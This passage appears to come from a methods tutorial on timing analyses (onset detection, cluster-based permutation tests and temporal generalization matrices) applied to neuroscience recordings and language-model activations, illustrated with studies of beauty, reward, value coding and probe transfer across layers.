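A stricter rule requires several significant steps in a row. In this example, a run of three begins at step 5. *General Markers of Conscious Visual Perception and Their Timing* counted only effects that lasted longer than 15 milliseconds. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* marked the start of the longest window above a threshold, which would also be step 5 in this example.

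Another option is to date the onset to the step where the curve has covered a chosen fraction of its rise. Halfway from 0.50 to the peak of 0.80 is 0.65, which the curve first exceeds at step 7. This rule is less sensitive to isolated noise, but it dates the onset too late because a difference is detectable before the curve reaches the chosen fraction.

Researchers can combine any of these rules with a bootstrap by applying the rule to every resampled curve, which gives an interval, such as steps 4 to 6, rather than a single step. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* used such bootstrap intervals for its onset times.

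The first-significant-step rule has a serious problem with false alarms. Nalborczyk and Bürkner, in *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, give the formula for the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests at level α:

1 − (1 − α)^m

If a researcher probes 50 steps for a label that the model doesn't represent at all, testing each step at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false "onset" would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, if the steps were independent. Neighbouring steps are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Testing each step at 0.05/50 = 0.001 keeps the chance at or below 5% but misses more weak signals, and the signal is usually weak near the onset.

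Requiring several detections in a row reduces false alarms, but the required number should come from data with shuffled labels. Adjacent layers share much of their content, so their false alarms tend to occur together. Three false alarms in a row are therefore likely to be more common than they would be with 50 independent steps, where they would occur in only about 0.6% of studies.

### Cluster-based permutation tests

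The usual remedy in neuroscience is the cluster-based permutation test, which judges whole runs of steps. For a single model, it works like this:

1. Find the steps above the single-step threshold, group neighbours into clusters, and add up each cluster's scores above chance. In the example, step 2 forms a cluster worth 0.06, and steps 5 to 10 form one worth 1.26.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, but keep each example's activations from all steps together. Refit every probe and record the largest cluster anywhere on the curve.
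3. Repeat the shuffle a thousand times or more. A real cluster is significant if it is larger than 95% of the recorded maxima.

If that cut-off were 0.20, the later cluster would pass and step 2 would not. Each shuffle contributes only its largest cluster, so the test covers all the steps at once. It also allows for the similarity between neighbouring steps, because shuffling preserves that similarity. A thousand shuffles with 50 layers and five folds require 250,000 probes, which is feasible because linear probes take little compute to fit.

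The shuffle has to match the question. If the label is whether each attempt at a problem succeeded, shuffling labels across all problems will make a probe that detects problem difficulty look significant. Shuffling only among attempts at the same problem tests for information about the attempt itself. Brain studies with many participants often randomly flip each participant's whole curve around chance instead.

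A significant cluster shows an effect somewhere within it, but not that the effect begins at the cluster's first step. That step has not been tested on its own and may be noise next to a real effect. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, adds that no common method of testing steps one by one tests for an onset either. A significant result at step 5 but not at step 4 doesn't show that their scores differ.

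Rousselet measured how much this matters by simulating 10,000 recordings with a true onset at 160 milliseconds and 50 trials per condition.

| Method | Typical error | Onsets placed too early |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster test | 34 ms late | 0.3% |
| False discovery rate | 22 ms late | 32.3% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms late | 1.5% |
| Change point | 24 ms late | 5.6% |

The false discovery rate method limits the expected share of false alarms among the steps it marks as significant. If many later steps have strong effects, the significance threshold for the other steps loosens, so false alarms before the onset become more likely. This is a particular concern for AI models, where late layers often give very high scores. The maximum-statistic method compares each step with the highest score anywhere in each shuffle, which guards against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Change-point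 detection directly estimates where the curve's behaviour changes. It did well, but it will also find a change in a curve with no effect, so researchers should first establish that an effect exists.

Nalborczyk and Bürkner propose fitting a smooth curve to all time points and participants together, and taking the onset as the point where the odds of a real effect pass a threshold. In their simulations of 20 participants, the average onset error was 2.8 milliseconds with this method, 7.6 with a cluster test and 133 with uncorrected tests. The simulated signal was also smooth, which probably helped. An abrupt change between two layers could be harder to locate with this method.

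### Why more data gives an earlier onset

Suppose a probe's true accuracy at some step is 55%, where guessing gives 50%. With 100 test cases, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, so the probe's true accuracy is one standard error above chance. A one-sided test at the 5% level will miss this difference about three times in four. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the same test will detect the difference more than nine times in ten.

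This can shift the onset by many steps. Suppose true accuracy starts at 50% and rises by half a percentage point per step. With 100 cases, the score must reach about 58.2%, which the true curve passes at step 17. With 1,000 cases, it must reach only about 52.6%, which the curve passes at step 6. Both studies test the same model, in which a little information is readable from step 1. More training examples can also make the onset earlier, because they give the probe better weights. The shift is smaller if the curve rises steeply. In the MEG tutorial's data, averaging more trials of the same picture raised the scores but hardly changed the onset.

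An onset is therefore an upper bound on when the information became readable. This holds only if the onset is not a false alarm and the analysis hasn't moved information backwards in time, as smoothing can. In a simulation in the MEG tutorial, a strong low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, made a signal detectable 40 milliseconds before it began. Averaging activations over a window of tokens has the same effect if the researcher labels the window by its middle token. Labelling it by its last token avoids the problem.

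The dependence on data also affects comparisons between labels. The tutorial simulated three signals of different strengths that all began at 50 milliseconds and peaked at 100. The measured onset was much earlier for the strong signal than for the weak one. Likewise, if harm appears at layer 8 and beauty at layer 15, that may be because the harm labels are cleaner or more numerous. One remedy is to use fewer examples for the easier label until both curves reach the same peak, then measure the onsets again. The researcher should also bootstrap the difference between the two onsets, because testing each curve separately doesn't show that one onset is earlier.

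For the same reason, failing to find an onset is only weak evidence that the information is absent. In *Temporal Dynamics of Ensemble Face Representations Under Magnocellular- and Parvocellular-Biased Visual Inputs*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded scalp electrical activity (EEG) while 24 adults judged the average gender of groups of faces. For red and green faces of equal brightness, the same-step curve had no significant cluster. But in the same condition, classifiers trained at 420 to 830 milliseconds worked across a broad range of test times. The second analysis tested a matrix of training and test times and prepared the trials differently, so it may have detected a signal too weak for the first.

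### Beauty and predicted reward in the brain

EEG research on natural scenes shows how to measure when evaluative information appears. *Characterizing Dynamic Neural Representations of Scene Attractiveness* (Kaiser, 2022) found that EEG signals reflected a scene's attractiveness within 200 milliseconds. Participants saw each scene for 1,450 milliseconds and then rated it, so the signal might have depended on long viewing or on the intention to judge. *Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing and task* (Nara, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities.

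Two experiments used the same 100 photographs, arranged in 50 pairs with similar content, one beautiful and one not. Classifiers given only simple visual features could not tell which picture in a new pair was the beautiful one. This control serves the same purpose as a text-only baseline for a language model. In one experiment, 29 people saw each photograph for only 100 milliseconds and rated its beauty. In the other, 27 people saw each photograph for the full 1,450 milliseconds but rated the time of day when the photographer took it.

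The researchers used representational similarity analysis rather than a trained probe. For each 50-millisecond bin, they measured how much the brain's response differed between every two scenes, then checked whether scenes with more different beauty ratings also produced more different responses. Beauty predicted the responses starting in the 100–150 millisecond bin in both experiments. In the time-of-day experiment, where beauty and time-of-day ratings were moderately correlated, controlling for time of day delayed the onset by one bin.

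Neither experiment differed significantly from the original at any time point, so early information about beauty doesn't seem to require long viewing or a deliberate judgement. The timing could still differ slightly, since the bins are wide and small differences could have gone undetected. The pictures were also chosen to differ clearly in beauty, and people may have judged it privately during an easy task. Peak times can be unstable. The original curve peaked at 500 to 550 milliseconds and the brief-viewing curve at 250 to 300, although the two curves did not differ reliably.

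An earlier study of faces, *Tracking cortical representations of facial attractiveness using time-resolved representational similarity analysis* (Kaiser and Nyga, 2020), shows how to apply controls at every time point. In 23 people, information about attractiveness first appeared in brain responses in the 100–150 millisecond bin. Controlling for the faces' sex, age and ethnicity, and for features from a face-recognition network, moved this onset by at most one bin. After the researchers removed the effect of average ratings, each person's own ratings still predicted their brain responses from 150 to 200 milliseconds, so the early signal partly reflected personal taste.

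The other line of research concerns expected reward. In *Whole-Brain Neural Dynamics of Probabilistic Reward Prediction*, Bach, Symmonds and colleagues (2017) trained 18 people on nine coloured discs. The filled portion of each disc indicated an average reward of £1, £2 or £3, and the colour indicated how variable the reward would be. A full disc meant the highest reward for some participants and the lowest for others, so the researchers could separate reward from appearance across the group, though not within one person. They recorded MEG during the two seconds before the reward was due and analysed it in 10-millisecond bins, using a cluster test.

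The disc's fill became decodable 70 milliseconds after the disc appeared, and the average reward became decodable at 120 milliseconds. The gap may partly reflect a difference in signal strength, since a weaker signal can be detected later, so it doesn't establish that the brain needs 50 milliseconds to turn appearance into value. Decoding was tested with a regression on the full data set, not by predicting held-out trials.

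One result in the study shows why an onset is only an upper bound. When Bach and colleagues converted the signals from 275 sensors into estimated activity at 13 sets of brain sources, the onset for average reward moved from 120 to 280 milliseconds. The brain activity was the same, but the conversion had lost some of the information. In an AI model, averaging over tokens or keeping only a few dimensions of each activation could delay an onset in the same way.

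### What a stronger probe changes

A linear probe can miss information that an activation encodes nonlinearly. Suppose a request is harmful when two features of an activation have the same sign, and harmless when their signs differ. The harmful cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the features can do better than an AUROC of 0.5 on these cases, but a small neural network can separate them perfectly. If a later layer multiplies the two features and adds the product to the activation, a linear probe will start to succeed there.

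If the network probe has its onset at layer 6 and the linear probe at layer 14, the model probably contained the information by layer 6 and made it linearly readable by layer 14. However, the network probe may have done some of the computation itself, which is King and Dehaene's objection to powerful decoders. Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports both linear and network probes. Some work on diffusion models uses information measures that need no probe. None of these methods shows whether the model uses the information, which requires a separate test.

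A control task can show how much a probe can memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers give each word a random label, which the probe can learn only by remembering words. Suppose a linear probe scores 70% on the real label and 55% on the random one, while a network probe scores 85% and 80%. The network probe scores higher on the real label, but it beats its control by only 5 points, compared with 15 for the linear probe. An earlier onset from the network probe would therefore be poor evidence that the model had already worked out the label.

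Stronger probes don't always give earlier onsets than linear ones, because they have more weights to fit and can do worse when examples are scarce. Linear and stronger probes should therefore use the same examples and folds, each with its own shuffled baseline.

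## Testing whether a probe from one step works at another

An onset shows when a label becomes readable, but not whether the model keeps encoding it in the same format afterwards. Researchers check this with a temporal generalization matrix, which they build by testing the probe from each step at every other step. This takes little extra computation because the probes already exist and applying one to another step needs only a weighted sum per example.

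### Building the matrix

Take again 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a model with 50 layers. The procedure is:

1. Save every prompt's activation at every layer.
2. Divide the prompts into five folds, with equal shares of harmful prompts and with related prompts in the same fold. Use this one division for all layers.
3. Train a probe on the layer-s activations of four folds.
4. Apply that probe, without refitting it, to the fifth fold's activations at every layer t, including s itself.
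5. Compute the AUROC at each t and enter it in row s, column t.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer s and every choice of test fold, then average the five matrices.
7. Shuffle the labels among the prompts and rebuild the matrix many times, to learn what scores chance alone produces.

No example used to train a probe at step s may appear in the test set at step t, however far apart the steps are. Drawing a new random split at each layer is an easy way to break this rule. Each probe would still be tested on unseen prompts at its own layer, so the diagonal scores wouldn't reveal the problem. But with an 80/20 split, about 80% of the test prompts at layer 30 would also have been used to train the probe at layer 10. If that probe overfits to individual prompts, its off-diagonal scores would be too high, and the information would look more stable across layers than it is.

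King and Dehaene put training time on the vertical axis and test time on the horizontal, so each row follows a single probe through the whole run. The diagonal is the same-step curve. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations*, which applies the method to the human motor cortex, records both accuracy and AUROC in each cell.

A 50-by-50 matrix has 2,500 cells, and about 125 of them would pass a 5% test by chance if the label were unreadable at every step. The cluster-based permutation test still works here, except that a cluster can now spread across both training steps and test steps.

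### How a change of direction lowers the score

A probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of activations. For two equally common classes with Gaussian noise, a formula gives the accuracy of the probe from step s at step t:

accuracy = Φ( w_s·Δ_t / (2√(w_sᵀ Σ_t w_s)) )

- w_s is the list of weights that the probe learned at step s.
- Δ_t is the gap between the class means at step t, the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one.
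- Σ_t is the noise covariance at step t. It records how much each entry of the activation varies within a class, and which entries vary together.
- Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The product w_s·Δ_t is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and the square root is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (Fang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) gives the error rate of any linear rule for two such classes. The formula above follows from this rate if the researcher resets the probe's threshold to the midpoint between the two average scores at step t, so that a uniform shift in the scores doesn't lower the accuracy. For AUROC, which needs no threshold, √2 replaces the 2.

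Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one unit in every direction, and each class mean lies 1.5 units from the midpoint. At its own step, the probe points along the gap between the means, so its accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93%. If the gap then turns by an angle θ while the noise stays the same, the accuracy becomes Φ(1.5 × cos θ).

| Change between s and t | Accuracy of t's own probe | Accuracy of s's probe at t | AUROC of s's probe at t |
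|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Direction turns 60° | 93% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Direction turns 90° | 93% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Direction turns 180° | 93% | 7% | 0.02 |
| Signal halves, same direction | 77% | 77% | 0.86 |

If the direction that encodes the information rotates by 60° by step t, a probe trained at an earlier step gets the same score as it would if the signal had halved. The two cases differ only in how well a new probe trained at step t performs, so researchers must compare each cross-step score with the score of a probe trained at the test step. A drop from 93% to 77% indicates a change in format only if the probe trained at step t scores above 77%.

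*Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, a study of how the brain matches what it sees against what it remembers, uses a stricter rule, counting a code as dynamic only where the transfer score is significantly lower than the same-time scores at both the training and test times. The 60° turn meets this rule because its transfer score is 77% and both same-time scores are 93%. The halved signal doesn't, because its transfer score and the same-time score at the test step are both 77%.

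The second comparison is useful because steps with a weak signal produce poor probes. Suppose the signal points the same way at steps 5 and 20 but is half as strong at step 5, and that with few examples the step 5 probe ends up 70° away from the true direction. That probe scores 60% at step 5 and 70% at step 20, where a well-fitted probe scores 93%. The step 20 probe scores 77% at step 5, so transfer works better from the strong step to the weak one than the reverse. King and Dehaene found the same asymmetry when they simulated slowly growing activity. A signal that grows without changing format can therefore produce an asymmetric matrix.

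When the signal is strong, a probe can stay accurate even after the direction changes. If the class means lie three units from the midpoint, same-step accuracy is 99.9%, and a probe 60° away from the current direction still scores 93%. Even at the original signal strength, a 30° change lowers accuracy only from 93% to 90%. A high transfer score therefore shows that the old probe is still useful, but the direction may have changed.

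A probe normally scores at chance when the information is in a new, unrelated format, because almost any two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically around 0.016 in magnitude. A score well below chance requires the new direction to point partly opposite to the old one, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

### Patterns in the matrix

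| Where the scores are high | Likely history of the information |
|---|---|
| A square | One format lasts throughout |
| A band along the diagonal | The format keeps changing, and each version is brief |
| Separate blocks on the diagonal | The format holds within each stage and changes between stages |
| Patches far from the diagonal, with low scores between | An earlier format returns after a gap |
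| Nowhere in a region, with AUROC below 0.5 | The format has partly or fully reversed |

Real matrices often mix these patterns. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* (Hebart, Bankson and colleagues, 2018) recorded MEG from 17 people who saw a cue for one of four tasks, such as judging an object's colour or its size. The object appeared two seconds after the cue. Task decoders trained during the wait for the object worked well throughout that period, and those trained after it appeared worked well throughout the object period, but decoders from one period mostly failed in the other, which produced two blocks in the matrix.

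Decoders trained during the last half second of waiting kept working for about 1.3 seconds after the object appeared, while those trained earlier worked for only about 200 milliseconds of that period. Averaging over each block would have hidden this difference. If people had remembered only the cue's appearance or meaning, the earlier decoders should have kept working too. Hebart and colleagues conclude that people formed a more abstract version of the rule just before they needed it.

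Two decoders may each work at the time they were trained on but fail at the other's. Brain researchers usually interpret this as a sign that different populations of neurons are active at the two times, as *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* does. In an AI model, the failure shows only that the direction differs, since the same entries of the activation can carry the label with different weights.

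When an earlier format returns, patches of successful decoding appear away from the diagonal. King and Dehaene describe a memory experiment in which researchers trained a classifier while people looked at indoor or outdoor scenes, then tested it while they held the scenes in mind. The classifier's success rose and fell four to eight times a second, so the original code seems to have returned in cycles. They also describe a reversal, in which a classifier trained on a picture's position just after it appeared scored below chance when the picture vanished.

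Reversals can also occur in language models, both between turns of a conversation and between layers. When Zacharopoulos and colleagues tested their late-layer probe for Greek word order on early layers, it labelled 98.0% of the subject-first sentences and 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as subject-first, so its overall accuracy was 49.3%, close to chance. The AUROC was significantly below 0.5, which means the probe also tended to rank the sentences backwards. A shifted threshold could explain why nearly every sentence fell into one class, but not the reversed ranking. When they trained a separate probe at each layer, most of the weights changed sign around layer 22. The probes used only four summary statistics of each layer's activations, such as the mean and variance, so the reversal may not hold for the full vectors.

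Poorly aligned trials can make a changing format look stable. In King and Dehaene's simulations, the matrix blurred in both directions when the same event happened at slightly different times in different trials. Suppose a model judges its own answer at token 200 in some runs and at token 400 in others. A probe trained at token 300 learns a mixture of the formats before and after the judgement, so it may work fairly well over a wide range of positions even if every run switches format abruptly.

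### How long each probe keeps working

The simplest way to summarize a matrix is to compare the width of its rows, which shows how long a probe keeps working, with how long the information stays readable. Zhang and colleagues report both durations for four levels of language in their experiment on typists, using decoders trained at the moment each item began.

| Information | Readable for | One decoder works for | Share of that time |
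|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1.1 s | 280 ms | 25% |
| Syllables | 1.4 s | 320 ms | 23% |
| Words | 2.8 s | 360 ms | 13% |
| Context | 3.0 s | 780 ms | 26% |

Measured in milliseconds, the code for context changes most slowly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that higher levels of language have slower codes. Measured as a share of the time that the information lasts, context is hardly different from letters, and words have the least stable code of the four. Researchers should report both figures, because information that lasts longer can produce a wider row even if its code is no more stable. Row width also depends on signal strength, since a strong signal takes longer to fall below the detection threshold even if its direction changes just as fast.

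Comparing rows with the diagonal deals with part of this problem. Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, recorded MEG from 21 people listening to two hours of stories. Features of each speech sound, such as voicing, could be decoded for about 300 milliseconds, but a decoder trained at any one moment worked for only about 80 milliseconds. A direct test confirmed that decoding lasted longer along the diagonal than along the rows. The scores were only around 51 to 52%, where guessing gives 50%, and the result is reliable only because each person heard about 50,000 speech sounds.

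Speech changes constantly, so the changing code could have come from the sound itself. To check, Gwilliams and colleagues built the same kind of matrix from the audio. It showed a square pattern, and a single decoder did as well as separate decoders for each moment, so the change happened in the brain. A study of an image generator could use the same control by building one matrix from the noisy images and another from the activations.

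Researchers can also train probes in one condition and test them in another. If both conditions go through the same formats at different speeds, the high scores move off the diagonal. For example, a probe trained at step 20 of a 50-step image run might work best at step 10 of a 25-step run. Gwilliams and colleagues saw a slight version of this effect. With decoders trained on all speech sounds, the band of high scores had an angle of 42 degrees for the shortest sounds and 47 degrees for the longest. An angle of 45 degrees would mean equal speed.

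### Value in the monkey prefrontal cortex

In the most relevant example from neuroscience, *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* (Enel, Wallis and Rich, 2020) tracked the value of an expected reward across a delay. Two macaques saw pictures that predicted rewards. Each picture stayed on the screen for 450 milliseconds, followed by a 1.5-second delay. A second image then signaled whether to move a joystick left or right, and a correct move earned the reward. The reward came about three seconds after the first picture appeared.

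Eight pictures covered four levels of value and two types of reward. Four predicted juice, and the other four predicted that a bar on the screen would grow, which the monkeys exchanged for juice every four trials. The researchers matched the two types so that the monkeys liked them about equally. In separate trials with a choice of two pictures, the monkeys picked the more valuable one more than 90% of the time. They were evidently keeping the value in mind during the single-picture trials used for decoding, because they moved the joystick faster when they expected a larger reward, even though the direction of the move was unrelated to the reward.

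Enel and colleagues recorded 798 units in the orbitofrontal cortex and 315 in the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas involved in valuing options. A unit is either one neuron or a few whose signals the electrode can't separate. The researchers used linear classifiers to identify which of the four values the picture predicted, and chance accuracy was 25%. Accuracy peaked at 93.5% in the orbitofrontal cortex, 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and at 77.6% in the cingulate cortex, at 450 milliseconds. Value stayed readable in both areas until the reward. The larger number of orbitofrontal units explained part of the difference in accuracy, but a small difference remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

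Few single units encoded the value for long. Over 70% of units in each area encoded it at some point, but only 6.9% of the orbitofrontal units and 10.2% of the cingulate units did so for more than half of the delay. About 1% encoded it for four-fifths of the delay. The same data supported opposite theories, depending on how the researchers sorted the units. When sorted by the time of their strongest encoding, the units formed a sequence that covered the delay, as if each passed the value on to the next. When sorted by how long they encoded value, they included a group that held it throughout. Both patterns held when the researchers ordered the units using half of the trials and checked the result on the other half.

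The matrices were also mixed. In the orbitofrontal cortex, scores were fairly even from about 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared until the joystick instruction, but before and after that period the high scores stayed close to the diagonal. In the cingulate cortex, there was weak transfer across most of the period, but the best scores were on the diagonal.

Enel and colleagues then searched the same populations for a readout that did not change over time. They averaged each unit's activity over the whole period from picture to reward, which removed most of the information about time, and kept the three dimensions along which the four values differed most. They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most improved the average score across the matrix. The best sets contained on average 107 of the 798 orbitofrontal units and 71 of the 315 cingulate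 units. When they combined both steps, a decoder trained at any moment in the delay worked at every other moment, including during the joystick task.

For the opposite search, they measured how local a code is by fitting a bell curve to each row of the matrix, centred on the training time, and dividing the curve's height above chance by its width. Choosing units to make this ratio large gave a readout that worked only near the training time. The stable and dynamic sets shared no more units than random sets would, so the two readouts used mostly different units from the same populations.

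The researchers scored both the stable and the dynamic readout on trials they had not used to choose the units, so neither search was guaranteed to succeed. However, they pooled units from 44 sessions as if they had recorded them together. Each value had only two pictures, so a classifier could have reached a high score partly by recognising pictures, especially just after they appeared. Finding a stable readout also doesn't show that any other brain area uses it.

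The 60° example shows how one signal can support both readouts. In this example, the gap between the classes has two parts at right angles, one that keeps its direction at every step and one that takes a new direction each time. If each part alone puts the class means 1.06 noise units from the midpoint, together they put them 1.5 units away, and the whole gap turns 60° between any two steps. Ordinary probes score 93% at their own step and 77% elsewhere. A probe that uses only the constant part scores 86% at every step, while one that uses only the changing part scores 86% at its own step and 50% at all others.

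A code can therefore be both stable and dynamic. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* reports a similar mixture without training any probes. It correlated the pattern of differences between conditions at each moment with the pattern at every other moment, and found a code that generalised over time but also had clearly dynamic periods. Enel and colleagues suggest that both forms are useful, because other brain areas can read a stable code at any time, while a changing code also carries information about elapsed time. They decoded elapsed time from the same units with a linear regression.

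A researcher can look for a readout that stays stable across steps by training one probe on activations pooled from many steps. The test should use new examples and include steps left out of training, because a pooled probe can succeed by adding up several short-lived directions. If the signal takes a completely new direction at each step, a probe trained on two steps still scores 86% at both, and one trained on 50 steps scores 58% at those steps. At a step left out of training, either probe scores 50%, no better than chance, which shows that it found no stable direction.

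### Three grades of evidence

Studies of AI models vary widely in how much of this procedure they carry out. Score curves alone are the weakest evidence about format. A curve that falls to chance and stays there suggests the information was transient, but a high, flat curve is equally consistent with a stable format and a constantly changing one.

Researchers usually compare the directions of two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. But errors in the weights lower the cosine. Suppose the model represents the information the same way at both steps, but each step's probe misses the true direction by 45°, in unrelated ways. The cosine between the probes is then only 0.5, as if the representation had turned by 60°. Each probe would still score 86% at both steps, so a matrix of each probe's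 accuracy at each step would correctly show no change. Researchers can estimate how much such errors lower the cosine by training two probes at the same step on separate halves of the data and measuring the cosine between them.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compares preference probes from different layers by the cosines between their directions and by how well each probe works at other layers. The directions from layers 29 to 59 had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers, while directions from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to them. A probe trained at any layer from 26 onwards predicted preferences well at any other layer in that range. The late-layer probes were therefore largely interchangeable for predicting preferences, even though a cosine of 0.5 might suggest a substantial change of format.

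The strongest of the three is a full matrix with held-out examples in every cell and a comparison with same-step decoding, because it directly tests whether the old probe still works. However, it may not identify the cause. In the simulations in *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes*, the matrices looked similar whether activity grew stronger in the same units or spread to new ones. The paper proposes also reporting the angle between probe directions and a measure of whether the weight falls on a few features or many. The angle can also reveal a gradual change in direction that wouldn't show up in the transfer scores when the signal is strong.

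## Telling a changed code from a weaker or shifted signal

A probe trained at step 10 can fail at step 50 even though the model still encodes the label in the same format. All the activations may have moved together, or the signal may have become weaker or come later. Different runs may have reached the same stage at different steps, or the probe's direction may have been unreliable from the start. Researchers can check for each of these before concluding that the format has changed.

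### Shifted averages

The two classes in the earlier examples have means 1.5 noise units on either side of the midpoint, so a good probe is 93% accurate. If every activation has moved 3 units toward the probe's harmful side by step 50, the harmful prompts now average 4.5 units above its threshold and the harmless ones 1.5 units above it. The probe still labels nearly every harmful prompt correctly but only 7% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy falls to 53%. The shift doesn't change the ranking of the prompts, so the AUROC stays at 0.98.

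Researchers who need accuracy rather than AUROC can centre the activations by subtracting each step's average, computed from the training folds. Centring needs no labels, but it assumes that every step has the same share of each class. If 90% of the runs still going at a late step are successful, the average lies 1.2 units from the midpoint, and centring introduces a new shift of that size. Computing the averages only from runs that reach both steps avoids this.

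Shifts like these are likely in reasoning models because the activations strongly encode the step number. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026, *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and recorded the activation just before each step's heading. Linear probes distinguished Step 1 from the other steps with over 99% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy for Step 5 was 58 to 77% at layer 0 and exceeded 90% only after layer 6.

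Step 1 may be easy to recognise simply because no reasoning precedes it. But the probes also worked when the prompt set no answer format, identifying Steps 1 to 5 with 83 to 93% accuracy at the best layers. Probes trained on shuffled step labels averaged 59%. A linear probe can hardly separate steps this well unless their average activations differ. The effect of this difference on a probe for another label depends on how much of the difference lies along that probe's direction.

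Some of the movement may also depend on whether the answer is right. Sun and colleagues found that between Steps 1 and 2, final-layer activations moved almost equally far in runs that ended in right and wrong answers (170.1 and 169.8 units). Between the last step and the answer, they moved 115.0 units in the right runs and 101.6 in the wrong ones. Centring removes only the movement both groups share, so a probe can still use this difference. Classifiers using late-step features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87, while those using early-step features averaged about 0.63. Because the model answered each question only once, some of this may reflect question difficulty. The early and late features also had separate classifiers, so the rise shows that correctness became easier to decode, but not whether the model encoded it differently.

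### Unequal noise

In King and Dehaene's simulations of growing activity, probes transferred better from steps with a strong signal to steps with a weak one than the reverse. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) found the opposite in simulations of two sets of brain scans with the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise. When the noise levels differed greatly, training on the noisy set and testing on the clean one gave accuracy more than 10 percentage points higher than the reverse.

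Either result is possible because noise has two effects. At the training step it makes the probe's direction less accurate, and at the test step it makes the classes harder to separate with any probe. Suppose researchers train a probe at each step on 1,000 examples of 4,000 numbers each, using the difference between the class averages as its direction. The true direction is the same at both steps, but the class averages lie 1.5 noise units from their midpoint at the clean step and 0.75 at the noisy one. The clean step's probe then misses the true direction by about 53°, and the noisy step's probe misses it by about 69°.

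| | Tested at the noisy step | Tested at the clean step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the noisy step | 60% | 70% |
| Trained at the clean step | 67% | 82% |

Transfer from the noisy step to the clean step is slightly better here than the reverse. With many more examples at the clean step, that step's probe would be nearly perfect and would score 77% at the noisy step, so transfer from clean to noisy would be better instead. The format is the same in both cases, so better transfer in either direction is not evidence that the format changed.

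Unequal noise can also hide a real change. Researchers often compare the transfer score with the lower of the two same-step scores, but Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, show that this sets the bar too low when one step is much noisier. They replace accuracy with a measure of distance. In simplified form, researchers rescale the activations so that the noise is one unit in every direction, then compute the gap between the class averages separately from two halves of the examples. The dot product of the two gaps (multiply matching entries and add the results) measures how strongly the classes differ. Using one half at step s and the other at step t gives the cross-step value. If the format is identical, that value should be

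expected value = √(value at s × value at t)

If the gap is 3 units at step s and 1.5 at step t, the same-step values are 9 and 2.25, and an unchanged format should give a cross-step value of 4.5. If the direction has turned by 60°, the cross-step value is 2.25, half the expected value. The usual comparison would show no change, because 2.25 is also the lower same-step value. Dividing the observed value by the expected one gives the cosine of the true angle, here 0.5. The formula doesn't work for accuracy, which flattens out near 100%, or for AUROC, which has the same problem.

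Sandhaeger and Siegel tried the method on MEG recordings from 19 people who watched moving dots at two levels of contrast. Information about contrast transferred between many pairs of time points, but just after the dots appeared, transfer was significantly weaker than an identical format would produce. Later it came close to the expected value. The code therefore changed at first and was largely stable afterwards. The test can show that two formats differ, but it can't prove that they are the same.

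Their paper also warns that the high-pass filters used to remove slow drifts from brain recordings can create false reversals. Researchers don't need such filters for a model's activations, so an AUROC below 0.5 is easier to interpret there.

A similar comparison can show whether a signal that differs between conditions has changed in strength or in format. In Hebart and colleagues' experiment, objects were easier to decode from brain signals when people judged an object's size or whether it was manmade than when they judged its colour or tilt. This advantage emerged about 540 milliseconds after the object appeared. Decoders trained on data from one kind of task worked just as well on data from the other, so the researchers concluded that the task had changed the strength of the object code but not its form. They could still have missed a small change in the code's direction.

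### A weaker signal or a later one

A late onset can mean that the signal arrived late or only that it was weak. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) had to separate these explanations when studying how people recognise partly hidden objects. Fifteen people saw pictures for 34 milliseconds each during an MEG recording. Classifiers could tell fully visible objects apart starting 79 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and accuracy peaked at 139 milliseconds. When 60% of the object was hidden, the onset moved to 123 milliseconds and the peak to 199. With 80% hidden, decoding failed, although people could still categorise the objects better than chance.

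The researchers then trained classifiers on fully visible objects at each moment and tested them at every moment on objects that were 60% hidden, then repeated this with the training and test objects swapped. This gave two matrices of scores, with matching training and test times on the diagonal. A delay should move the best scores off the diagonal, to opposite sides in the two matrices, while a signal that was only weaker should leave them on it. In the first matrix, 63% of the significant points fell on one side of the diagonal, and in the second, 66% fell on the opposite side, as expected from a delay.

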